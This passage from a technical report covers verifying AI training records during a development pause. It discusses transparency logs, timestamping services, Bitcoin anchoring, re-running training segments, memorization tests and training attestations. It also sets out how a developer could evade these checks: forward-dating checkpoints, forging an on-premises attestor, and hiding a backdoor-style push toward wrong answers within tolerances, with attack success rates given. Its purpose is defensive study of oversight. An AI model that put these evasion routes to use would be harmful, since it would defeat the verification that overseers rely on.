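In *Static Certificate Transparency*, the certificate-monitoring service MerkleMap refused to support the new logs and disputed the cost argument for them. It calculated that storing 20 TB in a database at Amazon's published rate would cost $27,600 a year, and that the whole service should cost no more than $100,000 to $200,000. Aas attributes the cost mainly to the database and also mentions the large machines needed to serve readers, but he does not itemise it, so outsiders cannot tell how much was avoidable.

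A log of checkpoints would be small. If 100 developers each logged an entry every hour, they would produce 876,000 entries a year. At 300 bytes each, that comes to about 260 MB, which fits on a phone. Every monitor, journalist and rival developer could keep the complete log, and if the operator rewrote a past entry, any of them could detect the change by comparing the new version with their own copy.

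*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, July 2026 draft) builds public logging into the certificate itself, which reduces the number and size of separate signatures.

### Rekor and SCITT

A developer could log checkpoints today with Rekor, the public log behind Sigstore's signing service. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes a new version, open since October 2025, that also uses tiles. It adds entries in batches, so it takes a few seconds to respond, but the response includes an inclusion proof. Sigstore advises users to store the proof with the file they signed.

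Rekor was built for software releases, and some of its features suit checkpoints poorly. It does not store the statements that users sign, so the run identifier and sequence number would have to appear elsewhere, and Rekor would protect only their hash. The new version has no search index, so anyone who wants to find all of a developer's entries has to scan the log. It also no longer returns a signed time, so users must get one from a separate service. Sigstore periodically opens a new log and freezes the old one soon afterwards, so the entries for a long training run could be split across two logs.

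The launch announcement said witnessing would follow soon. Sigstore's release notes list it as enabled in the version of 10 November 2025, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes it as part of the system. A verifier would still need to know who the witnesses are and how many of their signatures its software requires.

The IETF has meanwhile produced a more general standard. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026) sets out a common design for services that log signed statements about products. It comes from the Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) project. Each statement has a single issuer, which suits checkpoint entries because one developer signs one claim about one saved state. The architecture aims to let different logging services work together and to support different auditing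 and regulatory regimes. A companion draft, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), specifies the web requests and responses. With a common format, a law could require developers to log their checkpoints without tying them to one log operator.

### The same roles for checkpoints

RFC 9162 notes that its method could log any kind of data, given a rule about what to accept. Most of the roles in certificate logging carry over to a log of training checkpoints.

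| Role | Certificate logs | Checkpoint log |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Certificate authorities | AI developers |
| Operator | Google, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt and others | The developer, a shared body or a regulator |
| Monitor | Website owners and security researchers | Safety institutes, auditors, journalists, rival developers |
| Witness | Absent from RFC 6962 | Organisations with conflicting interests |
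| Party that rejects unlogged items | Browsers | None yet |

The log could accept only entries with a valid signature from a registered developer key. Without a register, strangers could flood the log with entries, and a developer could post under a key that nobody connects with that developer.

Monitoring a checkpoint log would be harder than monitoring a certificate log. A website's owner knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognize a false one. A checkpoint log's monitor would see only salted roots and a few public fields. It could report invalid signatures, gaps in a run's sequence numbers, forks, and a run whose entries suddenly stop, but it could not judge whether an unopened entry is true.

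Witnesses need to be organisations unlikely to conspire together. Five safety charities with the same funder would offer less protection than a university, a foreign government institute, a rival developer, an insurer and a newspaper. The work is light enough for any of them because a witness never needs to see a model.

Browsers also enforce the logging of certificates. RFC 6962 calls for browsers to reject certificates that arrive without a log's valid promise to include them. Chrome has applied such a rule to all newly issued certificates since 2018, and Firefox adopted one on desktop in 2025. A certificate that browsers reject is of little use to a website, so certificate authorities have a commercial reason to log everything they issue. An AI developer has no comparable reason to log every checkpoint, because its customers can use an unlogged model without noticing.

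### Who should run the log

The easiest arrangement is for each developer to run its own log. This needs nobody's permission and costs almost nothing with static files. But the party under suspicion then holds the key that signs the tree heads, and can prepare a split view at any time. All protection comes from outside witnesses and monitors, who would have to follow a separate log for every developer. An obscure log might attract very few of them. The developer could also shut the log down during a dispute and blame a technical fault.

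A shared log is harder to corrupt. Entries from different developers sit in one tree, so changing one developer's May entry alters every later root, including those that competitors have saved with their own proofs, and those competitors have good reason to report the change. A shared log also gives monitors and witnesses a single place to watch. However, it depends on one operator, which could go bankrupt, be hacked or turn away a developer it disliked. The certificate system reduces this risk by using several logs at once. According to the IETF draft, browser policies often require promises from two or more logs for each certificate. Developers could easily do the same by sending each 185-byte entry to two shared logs run by different operators.

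A regulator that runs a log can require entries by law, fine developers that fail to make them, and keep the register of keys. It is also likely to outlast a start-up or a charity. But a government that wanted to protect a leading national company might help it backdate a checkpoint, and foreign rivals would suspect this even if it never happened. An official log might also be closed to the public, which would remove most of the monitors.

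Two shared logs with mixed witnesses look like the best of these options for a developer that wants both critics and competitors to believe it. Regulators could still require developers to use such logs and check that they do, much as browser makers set the rules for certificate logs that other companies run.

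## How the date itself is established

A shared log fixes the order of its entries, so everyone can agree that the developer's 26 May entry came sixth. But the log alone does not establish that the entry was added on 26 May, because the time in each tree head comes from the operator's own clock.

A convincing date therefore has to come from outside the log. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes two ways to date a document. To show that it existed before some moment, someone has to use it to cause an observable event, such as the publication of its hash. To show that it was made after some moment, its author has to include something that nobody could have predicted earlier. Most dating services only help with the first, which is what the developer needs for its May model.

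The operator can get an outside date for the tree head instead of for each entry. The root covers every entry below it, so a reliable date on the head shows that all six entries existed by then. With one request a day, the operator could date every developer's entries to within a day.

### Timestamping authorities

A timestamping authority is a service that signs statements certifying that a hash existed at a given time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, sets the standard format for these statements.

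The log's operator sends a request containing the hash of the tree head and the name of the hash function. It can add a nonce, a large random number that it uses only once, and ask for a particular policy. The authority returns a signed token with these fields:

- the same hash and, if the request had one, the same nonce
- the time in UTC, to the second or finer
- optionally, a margin of error for that time
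- a serial number that the authority never reuses
- the policy under which the authority issued the token

The operator checks the signature, the hash and the nonce. A matching nonce shows that the reply is new.

RFC 3161 forbids the authority from examining the hash, except to check its length, and from naming the requester in the token. The authority learns nothing about the model, but the token does not show whose model it is. The developer's signature on the log entry links the model to the developer.

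If a token gives 18:00:00 with a margin of one second, the authority created it between 17:59:59 and 18:00:01. The order of two tokens is certain only if their times differ by more than the two margins combined or the authority guarantees the order. A one-second margin is far more precise than a log of weekly checkpoints needs.

The main weakness is the authority's private key. A thief who steals it in August can sign a token dated May for a model that finished training in August. Adams and colleagues warn that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones. An authority that has kept a record of every token it issued may be able to tell the genuine tokens from the forged ones. They also suggest getting tokens from two authorities, so that a forger needs both keys. A second token also helps if one authority is dishonest, and it is easy enough to get that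 a checkpoint log should always have one.

### Linked timestamps and the newspaper

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a design in which even a dishonest service could not backdate. A client sends the service a hash and receives a signed certificate that also covers the previous client's request. The nth certificate is

Cn = (n, tn, idn, yn, Ln), with Ln = (tn−1, idn−1, yn−1, H(Ln−1)),

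where t is the time, id the client's number, y the client's hash and L the link to the request before. Once the next request arrives, the service also tells the client who made it.

Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, which has to contain yn, the hash from the doubted certificate, and then ask the client after that. To give an August hash a May date, the service would have to put it into certificates that other people have held since May. Otherwise it would have to invent a chain of false clients longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

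The chain places each request between its neighbours, so it gives a precise date only when requests are frequent. It also depends on clients keeping their certificates. A second version links each certificate to several earlier ones, so the check still works if some clients have lost theirs.

Bayer and colleagues replaced the chain with a Merkle tree and suggested printing its root in a newspaper, which libraries would keep on microfilm. In a June 1994 message that May (1994) reposted in *coming soon*, Haber wrote that weekly roots had been appearing in the Sunday New York Times for more than two years. Surety, which sells such timestamps, says in *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* that customers can check one against the printed value without involving the company. That claim is plausible because the check needs only the hashes and an old newspaper.

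A checkpoint log could do the same with a weekly notice of 64 characters. To change the root afterwards, a forger would have to alter paper copies in libraries around the world. However, the date would only be accurate to within a week.

### Anchoring in Bitcoin

Bitcoin's ledger grows by one block about every ten minutes. Miners compete to add each block by doing a lot of computation, and changing an old block means redoing that work for it and every later block. A block's 80-byte header contains a time and a Merkle root of the block's transactions. Anyone who puts a hash into a transaction can therefore show later that the hash existed when the miner made the block.

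OpenTimestamps, a free service that the developer Peter Todd launched in 2016, combines many users' hashes so that they can share one transaction:

1. The user sends a hash to an aggregation server.
2. Every second, the server joins the hashes it has received into a Merkle tree and sends the root to a calendar server, which promises to get it into Bitcoin.
3. The calendar server puts a hash covering many such roots into one transaction.
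4. A few hours later, the user downloads the path of hashes from the original file to the block header.

A verifier who has that path and a copy of Bitcoin's ledger can check the date without contacting either server. The servers cannot forge a date, but the proof stays incomplete if the calendar disappears before the user downloads the path. The method handles very large numbers of files. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd used it to timestamp the archive's 750 million files.

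The time in a block is less reliable than the order of the blocks, because the miner fills it in. Other computers on the network reject a block dated more than two hours ahead of their own clocks. They also require its time to be later than the median of recent blocks, which leaves a dishonest miner some room to date a block too early. Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, proposed a cautious reading. The verifier takes the latest time found in the block and the N − 1 blocks after it, then adds two hours:

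T = max(time of blocks x to x + N − 1) + 2 hours

This is a safe "existed by" date if an honest miner made at least one of the N blocks. If dishonest miners control a share q of the computing power, the chance that they made all N blocks is q^N. If they control a fifth of the power and there are six blocks, that chance is about 0.006%.

Tom Harding objected on the same mailing list that the formula covers only an unbroken run of blocks. Dishonest miners could instead build a rival chain, and with half the computing power they would be certain to have N blocks of their own eventually. Todd conceded that he had assumed miners would not give up revenue to make a false timestamp. He added that a verifier with an up-to-date copy of the main chain would reject a timestamp on a losing chain. If dishonest miners hold more than half the power, Todd considers the situation hopeless, because they can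 reject everyone else's blocks and advance the clock by as little as one second per block.

These doubts matter little for a pause. Todd estimates that block times are very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. To pass off an August checkpoint as a May one, miners would have to keep Bitcoin's block timestamps three months behind the real date, and everyone who used Bitcoin could see that.

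### Several independent clocks

Each witness that checks a log's tree heads could add a time from its own clock. If there are five witnesses and the verifier assumes that at most two are dishonest, it should sort the five times and use the third-earliest. At least one of the three earliest times came from an honest witness, so the tree head existed by the third-earliest time. In general, if up to f witnesses may be dishonest, the safe date is the (f + 1)th earliest.

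Haber and Stornetta suggested using a document's hash to seed a random generator that picks k witnesses, all of whom must sign. If a fraction ε of the population is dishonest, a cheat has to try about (1/ε)^k hashes to find one that selects only accomplices. Haber and Stornetta noted that the cheat would also need a plausible document behind that hash. Salted checkpoints remove this obstacle, since changing the salt gives the same checkpoint a new hash with almost no computation. With a third of the population dishonest and twelve witnesses, a cheating developer would need about 531,000 tries, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. A fixed panel is therefore safer for a checkpoint log.

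| Source of time | What the user sends | What comes back | Who has to be honest | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log operator | The entry | A signed tree head with a time | The operator | Seconds, if the operator is honest |
| RFC 3161 authority | A hash | A signed token | The authority, and anyone able to copy its key | About a second |
| Linked timestamps with a newspaper | A hash | A path to the printed root | Nobody in particular, as long as old copies survive | A day or a week, depending on the newspaper |
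| OpenTimestamps | A hash | A path to a Bitcoin block | Miners with most of the computing power | Two to three hours, or a day to be safe |
| Five witnesses | A tree head and consistency proof | Up to five signed times | Any three of the five | Seconds to minutes |

These methods have different weaknesses and cost little to combine. A sensible design would be to get timestamp tokens from two authorities in different countries every day and anchor the same tree head in Bitcoin. A forger would then have to steal both authorities' signing keys and get help from most of the world's Bitcoin miners.

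### "Not after" and "not before"

All five methods establish only that a checkpoint was created no later than a given date. As Haber and Stornetta point out, a timestamp is generally evidence only against backdating, because the document may be older than its timestamp.

The missing half becomes important when a pause ends. For example, a developer could train a much better model in July and August, during the pause, and keep the checkpoints off the log. It could then officially resume training on 1 October, log the old checkpoints at a rate of one a week, and release the model in December, claiming to have trained it in October and November. Every timestamp would be correct, but the developer would still have broken its pause. Claiming that something happened later than it did is called forward-dating.

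Showing that an entry was not made before a given time requires a value that nobody could have known earlier. This value can be the hash of the newest Bitcoin block or the output of a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. If an entry contains the value published at noon on 8 October, nobody could have made it before then. Combined with the entry's own timestamp, this places the entry's creation within a short window.

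The window applies only to the entry. The developer can create a new entry for three-month-old weights by hashing its July weights together with the October value, much as someone can photograph an old painting next to today's newspaper.

The random value can date the weights only if it is used in the training. Haber and Stornetta describe something similar for a telephone switch that cannot process a call without linking information from the previous call. The timestamp is then part of the event, which gives the event an earliest and a latest possible date. A developer could use the public value from 8 October as the seed for shuffling the next segment's training data. The order of the data affects the resulting weights, so a verifier who reruns the segment with that seed should arrive at the developer's next checkpoint. A checkpoint saved in July would not match. If the checkpoints do match,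 the segment must have been trained after the value was published and before the timestamp on the next entry.

The starting point needs a date too. If the October run continues from the May model, the May entry dates it. If the run starts from scratch, the developer should also use a public random value to generate the initial weights.

This method dates only the segments that a verifier re-executes, and it works only if the training is repeatable. The developer could still benefit from secret work over the summer by repeating a recipe it perfected in July or by using the July model to write training data for the October one.

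### Delay functions and idle machines

A verifiable delay function seems at first like a way to prove a pause. It is a calculation that nobody can speed up much by adding machines, because each step needs the result of the one before, but whose answer anyone can check quickly. A common version squares a number x over and over, T times in all, modulo a large number N:

y = x^(2^T) mod N

Nobody must know the factors of N, because anyone who did could compute y faster. On 1 June, the developer could derive the input x from its last checkpoint and a fresh public random value, then run the calculation all summer and publish the result y on 1 September.

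The result would show that some minimum time had passed, based on how fast the best available hardware can do T squarings. It would not show whether the developer trained a model during the three months of summer, because the calculation occupies one processor and leaves the developer's other chips free for training. Running a copy on every chip would not solve this, because a sequential calculation uses only a small part of a modern AI chip, and the verifier would still have to know how many chips the developer has.

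Delay functions could be more useful against a forged log. The operator could run one continuously and mix each new tree root into it. Suppose the operator and its witnesses decide on 26 August to insert a false entry for 26 May. They would have to redo 92 days of calculation while the genuine version kept advancing. On a machine s times as fast as the honest one, catching up takes 92/(s − 1) days. This is 92 days at twice the speed but only about ten at ten times the speed, so the protection depends on the forgers not having much faster hardware. A daily anchor in Bitcoin gives stronger protection for less effort.

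### WoSign's December certificates

In 2016, a certificate authority was caught backdating certificates to get around a deadline. Browser makers were phasing out SHA-1, an ageing hash function, and certificate authorities had to stop issuing certificates that used it from 1 January 2016. Firefox and Chrome enforced this by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date on or after that day. But as Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, explained in its report on the case, the authority chooses the start date, so it could issue a certificate in January and date it December.

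WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, did this for more than fifty certificates. The practice came to light after security researchers tested an automated service from StartCom, a company WoSign had bought, and received a SHA-1 certificate dated 20 December 2015. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* sets out the evidence it then gathered:

- **Log times.** Three certificates with December start dates contained signed promises from certificate logs dated January. One had a start date of 20 December and a log time of 18 January. An authority has to obtain such a promise before it signs the certificate around it, so WoSign cannot have signed this one before 18 January.
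- **Working days.** WoSign had issued 939 SHA-1 certificates from one template, almost all on Chinese working days. But 62 of them were dated Sunday 20 December.
- **Twin certificates.** One website had both a backdated SHA-1 certificate and a modern one dated 5 January. Their log times were 17 seconds apart.

An earlier version of Mozilla's page also used the order of entries in WoSign's own log. The certificates had start dates roughly in sequence up to 31 December and were followed by 64 certificates all dated 20 December.

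Only the log times from January were cryptographic proof of backdating past the deadline. The other evidence was circumstantial, and Mozilla's counts ranged from 62 to about 67. WoSign first denied the backdating, then admitted to 64 cases, according to the PKI Consortium (2016). Of these, WoSign described nine as harmless because it had issued them on 31 December, and attributed six to a software bug.

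In October 2016, Mozilla announced that it would distrust new certificates from WoSign and StartCom. It also blocked the backdated certificates, stopped accepting audits from WoSign's auditor, Ernst & Young Hong Kong, and said it would eventually remove the affected root certificates from its trusted list (Mozilla, 2016).

Browsers did not yet require authorities to log every certificate. If they had, every backdated certificate would have contained a log's promise dated January, and Mozilla would not have needed to study Chinese working days. The log would have had to be independent, since WoSign could have lied about the time in its own. Someone also has to compare the log's time with the certificate's start date. The three certificates with January log times contained proof that they were backdated, but the browsers' SHA-1 check used only the start date. Backdating would have been pointless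 if browsers had applied the deadline to the log's time instead.

A pause agreement should do the same, and define its cutoff by the outside timestamp instead of any date in the developer's records.

### Keeping old dates valid

The evidence for a date can weaken over the years. Authorities replace their signing keys, and cryptographers find faults in old hash functions, as they did with SHA-1.

When a timestamping authority retires a key, RFC 3161 requires it to revoke the matching certificate and recommends giving a reason. If the reason is harmless, such as the end of the service, tokens issued before the revocation remain valid. If the authority gives no reason, verifiers must treat every token signed with that key as invalid. An authority that forgets to give a reason could therefore invalidate years of a log's dates.

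The remedy is to timestamp the old evidence again while it is still sound. If a new authority signs a May 2026 token in 2030, before anyone can forge the old signature, a verifier in 2035 can still rely on the May 2026 date. The new timestamp has to cover the document as well as the old certificate, because the certificate contains only the old hash of the document. If someone later learns to make another document with the same hash, a renewal that covers only the certificate will fit both documents. Haber and Stornetta proposed renewal in 1991 but said it was enough to timestamp the certificate alone, a mistake they and Bayer corrected in 1992.

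Gondrom (2007), in *ERS*, turned renewal into an internet standard, RFC 4998, in which one timestamp on the root of a hash tree can cover a whole group of documents. Brandner and Hunter (2004), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an early draft, distinguish two procedures:

- **Timestamp renewal** deals with weak signatures and expiring certificates. The archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one for it. It does not need the original documents.
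- **Hash-tree renewal** deals with a weakening hash function. The archive has to hash the original documents again with a new function, along with their earlier timestamps, and get a new timestamp for the result.

A log's operator can carry out timestamp renewal for everyone, but only part of hash-tree renewal, because it never had the checkpoints. It can rehash the log's entries, but the value inside each entry still comes from the old hash function. Each developer would have to reread its stored checkpoints and publish new hashes, which for a year of weekly 14 TB checkpoints means reading about 730 TB. When a checkpoint is later opened for verification, its data would have to match both the old and new hashes.

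Developers can reduce this risk from the start by hashing each checkpoint with two different functions, such as SHA-256 and BLAKE3, and publishing both hashes. The second hash adds 32 bytes to an entry, and a forger would need a second checkpoint that matched both. If one function weakened, the other would still protect the record while the developer renewed it. A developer that had deleted the checkpoint by then could not renew the record.

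## Checking a training record after it is opened

A timestamped entry can show when the May checkpoint existed, but not how the September model was trained from it. In the earlier example, the developer says that its September model is the May checkpoint plus a few hours of safety fixes, while critics suspect two months of heavy training. Suppose the developer claims to have run 600 training steps in late August. It logged a new checkpoint after every 200 steps and released the third as the September model. The verifier asks the developer to open the record, which means handing over the May checkpoint, the three later ones, and the data, code and settings for each training segment between them.

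The developer cannot tailor the record to the verifier's tests, because the log fixed every checkpoint and training item in advance. Without a log, a developer that learned which segment the verifier wanted to re-run could make that segment genuine and put the false part elsewhere. The verifier still has to test the logged contents, because the developer may have invented them before logging them.

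### Matching files and joining segments

The verifier first hashes each file, adds the salts, and compares the resulting root with the one in the log entry. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar step for scientists who check each other's models. The scientist who trains the model records one Merkle root per epoch (a full pass through the training data) on a shared ledger. For each segment under review, the verifier receives the starting checkpoint, the list of data batches, the final weights and the Merkle paths, and checks them against the root.

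Matching files to entries does not show that the segments belong to one run. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their protocol, as described, would let someone commit honest segments from one run and submit the model from another. To prevent this, the verifier has to check that each segment ends at the weights where the next begins, and that the last one ends at the submitted model. This check needs only the committed hashes, so it takes very little compute, but Nguyen and colleagues leave it to a full implementation.

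The entry format described earlier makes this check almost automatic. Each checkpoint has a single entry, which marks the end of one segment and the start of the next, so the developer cannot supply two versions of it. *OVIG* (Su, Yao et al., 2026) uses the same arrangement in a system for auditing companies that train models for others. It also ties the first checkpoint to the declared starting model and the last to the model the customer receives. If the training was supposed to change only some of the weights, the auditors check that the rest have not changed.

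In the June case, the first segment must start from the checkpoint in the 26 May entry, and the third must end at the released model, allowing for any logged conversion to a shorter number format. The optimizer state must also carry over, unless the record lists a fresh start.

### Re-running a segment

Even if every join is correct, the developer may never have done the training in between. The verifier can test this by rerunning the logged code on the logged data in the logged order. If the verifier can test only some segments, it should pick them using a random value published after the developer's last entry, so that the developer could not have known which ones to make genuine.

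The idea comes from proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme for showing that someone had trained a model. Later researchers showed that a cheater could forge the records used in early versions of the scheme with less computation than honest training takes.

The verifier's result will rarely match the logged checkpoint exactly, even if the developer is honest. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1, 100 million and minus 100 million gives either 0 or 1, depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. AI chips split up long sums differently from one chip model to another, and sometimes from one run to another, and the small differences build up over many training steps. Since the hashes will usually differ, the verifier has to measure how far apart the two sets of weights are and allow some tolerance.

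Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a normalised error:

e = ‖Ŵi − Wi‖ / [ ½ ( ‖Ŵi − Wi−1‖ + ‖Wi − Wi−1‖ ) ]

Here Wi−1 and Wi are the logged weights at the start and end of the segment, Ŵi is the verifier's result, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. The formula divides the distance between the two end points by the average distance the two runs moved. A segment counts as reproducible if e is below a tolerance ε with probability greater than 1 − δ, where the only randomness is hardware noise.

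Suppose the logged weights moved 10 units in the first 200 steps of fixes, the verifier's re-run also moved 10 units, and the two ended 0.3 units apart. The error is 0.03. Suppose instead that the developer had trained all summer and the logged end point was 60 units from the May checkpoint. The re-run still moves only 10 units, so the two end points are at least 50 units apart and the error is at least 50/35, or about 1.4. The error reaches its maximum of 2 if the developer did no training and logged the starting weights again as the end point.

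The tolerance ε must be high enough to accept honest developers but low enough to catch cheats. Nguyen and colleagues have the verifier train its own model, re-execute segments of that run, and set ε at ten times the largest error it finds. Their error formula divides only by the re-run's movement. For a small image network whose calculations did not repeat exactly, this method gave tolerances as high as 0.84, which leaves room for some tampering.

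Another approach is to remove the noise by forcing every calculation into a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that this made training repeat exactly, bit for bit, on a model of 7 billion parameters, and took 1.6% to 8.2% more time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The verifier could then simply compare hashes. However, large runs often use tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across several chips. The existing way to make that repeat exactly cuts the bandwidth between the chips by 64% to 89%, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing new software for it.

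The verifier also needs suitable hardware, and a frontier developer's may be too expensive or specialised to copy. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could re-run the chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier would then pick one of the shorter segments, and the process would repeat until the segment was short enough for the verifier to re-run on its own hardware.

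The disputed part of the June record takes little compute to check, because the developer claims only a few hours of training. The verifier can re-run all 600 steps, and if the real training lasted two months, the result will be far from the released model. Re-running the months of training that led to the May checkpoint would take as much compute as the original run, so the verifier can only re-run a sample of it.

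### A seed taken from the data

Re-execution shows that the logged data leads from one checkpoint to the next, but it doesn't rule out that the developer searched for a dataset or data order that happens to produce the model it already had. Choi and colleagues make such a search much harder by not letting the developer choose the order.

The developer hashes each training item, d1 to da, and hashes the results together to get a seed:

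s = H( H(d1), H(d2), …, H(da), srand )

The developer chooses the last value, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public random generator turns the seed s into the initial weights and the order of the training data. Changing a single bit of one item changes the seed, which produces an unrelated order and unrelated initial weights. If a developer claims a false dataset, its real checkpoints will therefore not fit the order that dataset produces. Choi and colleagues argue that finding a second dataset that fits is probably infeasible, but they have not proved it.

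A checkpoint log could add the public random value from the previous section to the same hash, so that one seed ties the segment to both its data and an earliest date.

### The memorization test

Re-executing every segment takes as much compute as the original training. Choi and colleagues found a test that takes less compute and that a verifier can apply to every segment. It relies on a language model doing slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it was never trained on.

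Loss measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The memorization of an item d at a checkpoint W is the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on d:

M(d, W) = average held-out loss − loss on d

If a model's average held-out loss is 3.0 and its loss on a data point d is 2.9, then M, its memorization of d, is 0.1. In an honest run, average memorization of a segment's data jumps at the checkpoint right after that segment and then slowly fades. If the developer made up the checkpoint, the jump does not appear where it should. The verifier can check this by running the model on a sample of the data, without doing any training.

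The verifier can use the same measurements to put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. It ranks the held-out items by how much their memorization rose over the segment and finds the level below which the lowest tenth fall. Skipped items should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should also fall below that level. Items used in training should do so less often. If 4% of the segment's declared items fall below the level, at most about 40% of the declared items can have been skipped, because a larger share would have pushed the figure above 4%. A high limit is a reason to re-execute the segment but does not prove cheating, since the true share may be lower.

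Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested models of up to a billion parameters from Pythia, an open family whose training data order is published. Memorization became clearer in larger models but appeared weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. With a 1% sample of each segment's data, the new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting re-execution.

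The memorization test cannot detect extra training data, because the verifier does not know what to look for. Choi and colleagues showed this by secretly adding data to one segment of the GPT-2 run, 50% more web text in one case and 5% computer code in another. The memorization test missed both additions. But the weights had moved unusually far in the altered segment, and re-execution then gave a clearly different result. A developer can still escape detection by adding a modest amount of data to a few segments, so the method cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In the June case, the critics suspect undeclared training, so the verifier has to rely mainly on re-execution.

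### Reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues' method does not cover reinforcement learning. In ordinary pretraining, the developer has the dataset before training starts and can hash it to get the seed. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data by attempting tasks, and later attempts depend on what it learned from earlier ones, so the developer has no complete dataset to hash in advance.

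This gap matters more now than it did in 2023. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that reinforcement learning is increasingly important to frontier models' abilities, though pretraining still uses the most computing power. A method limited to fixed datasets could not have checked the reinforcement learning that OpenAI said it had stopped in August 2026. The safety fixes in the June case might also use reinforcement learning.

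A log could help with part of this. The developer could record every attempt and its score as training data, and commit to them in the next entry. The verifier could then re-run the segment to check that those attempts and scores led to the logged weights. It would also have to check that the scoring program gave the recorded scores and that the model produced the attempts. To check the attempts, it could generate some of them again from the logged checkpoints and random seeds. Hardware noise makes it harder to reproduce them, because a tiny numerical difference can change one word and everything the model writes after it.

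### Checking during training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the re-execution into the training run. A program on the developer's machines records every update to the weights, immediately repeats about 1% of the updates, and produces a signed certificate that a verifier can check with little computation. The paper calls this certificate a "witness", but it is unrelated to the witnesses that sign a log's tree heads.

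For each update, the program records four kinds of information:

- a fingerprint of the weights before and after
- a hash of the optimizer state before and after
- a hash of the training data in that batch
- a random number calculated from these values and the previous record, which decides whether to repeat the update

The developer cannot falsify only the unchecked updates, because the random number that selects updates for checking depends on values the program has already recorded. The verifier also checks that each update starts from the state where the previous one ended. To stop a developer from restarting until no false update is selected, the verifier issues a single-use number for each run and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

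Hashing all the weights after every update would be slow, so the program hashes a smaller projection of them. It multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q, which has l columns, fewer than θ has, and hashes the result, θQ. A change to the weights can leave θQ the same only if it alters at least l + 1 weights in each row it changes. Spot checks of individual weights are then more likely to find it.

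Liu and Sharma prove a guarantee from this that is weak in the worst case. For a model with 2 billion parameters, a projection that keeps 2,000 values per row and a 1% checking rate, the proof guarantees only about a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of detecting a change hidden in one row of one update. Their experimental results are more encouraging. Liu and Sharma trained altered versions of a 100-million-parameter model specifically to get past the projection, and every one they report failed the check. The system also caught secretly added training data, which the memorization test could not reliably detect.

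A pause violation would be much easier to detect than a change hidden in one row. If checkers repeat a random 1% of updates, and repeating a falsified update always exposes it, a developer that falsifies 300 updates has about a 5% chance of escaping detection (0.99^300). Two months of hidden training would involve far more than 300 updates.

Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On two H100 chips, the checks made the largest model take at most 1.19 times as long to train and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. If the same ratio held at frontier scale, a 90-day run would take about 17 days longer. That is a substantial delay for a developer racing competitors, though the verifier does only a small share of the work.

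The greater difficulty is that the recording program runs on machines the developer controls. The fast version obfuscates the code of the attestor, the part that signs the records, to protect it. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge the attestor's output, extract its code or modify it without breaking the certificate. This may be reasonable for their main purpose, making published research easier to trust, but a frontier developer accused of breaking a pause has skilled engineers, months of time and a strong motive to reverse-engineer the attestor. Publishing the certificate's hashes in a checkpoint log as training proceeds would stop the developer from replacing the certificate afterwards, but not from forging it during the run. A version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of obfuscation would avoid this assumption but be slower.

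### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Setting a tolerance for the distance between re-run and recorded weights becomes less reliable as segments get longer. Honest re-runs drift further apart over more steps, so the verifier has to accept larger differences, and a cheat can hide a deliberate change within that larger tolerance.

Su and colleagues' system compares gradients instead. A gradient is the list of adjustments that the training algorithm would make to the weights for a given batch of data. After rerunning a segment, the auditors compute the gradient at their own end point and at the logged one, using the same batch. They then check how the differences are spread across individual values, since a single overall distance can miss a large change in a few places. To decide how much difference is normal, they first repeat honest training on various chips and multiply the resulting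 differences by a safety factor of three. Su and colleagues used nine Nvidia chip models and one AMD model.

In the hardest test, a cheating trainer tried to make the model give a chosen wrong answer on particular examples. The trainer added a push towards that answer to the normal updates, as strong as the check allowed. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the verifier used a limit on the distance between weights.

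| Model | 1 step per segment | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (language model) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

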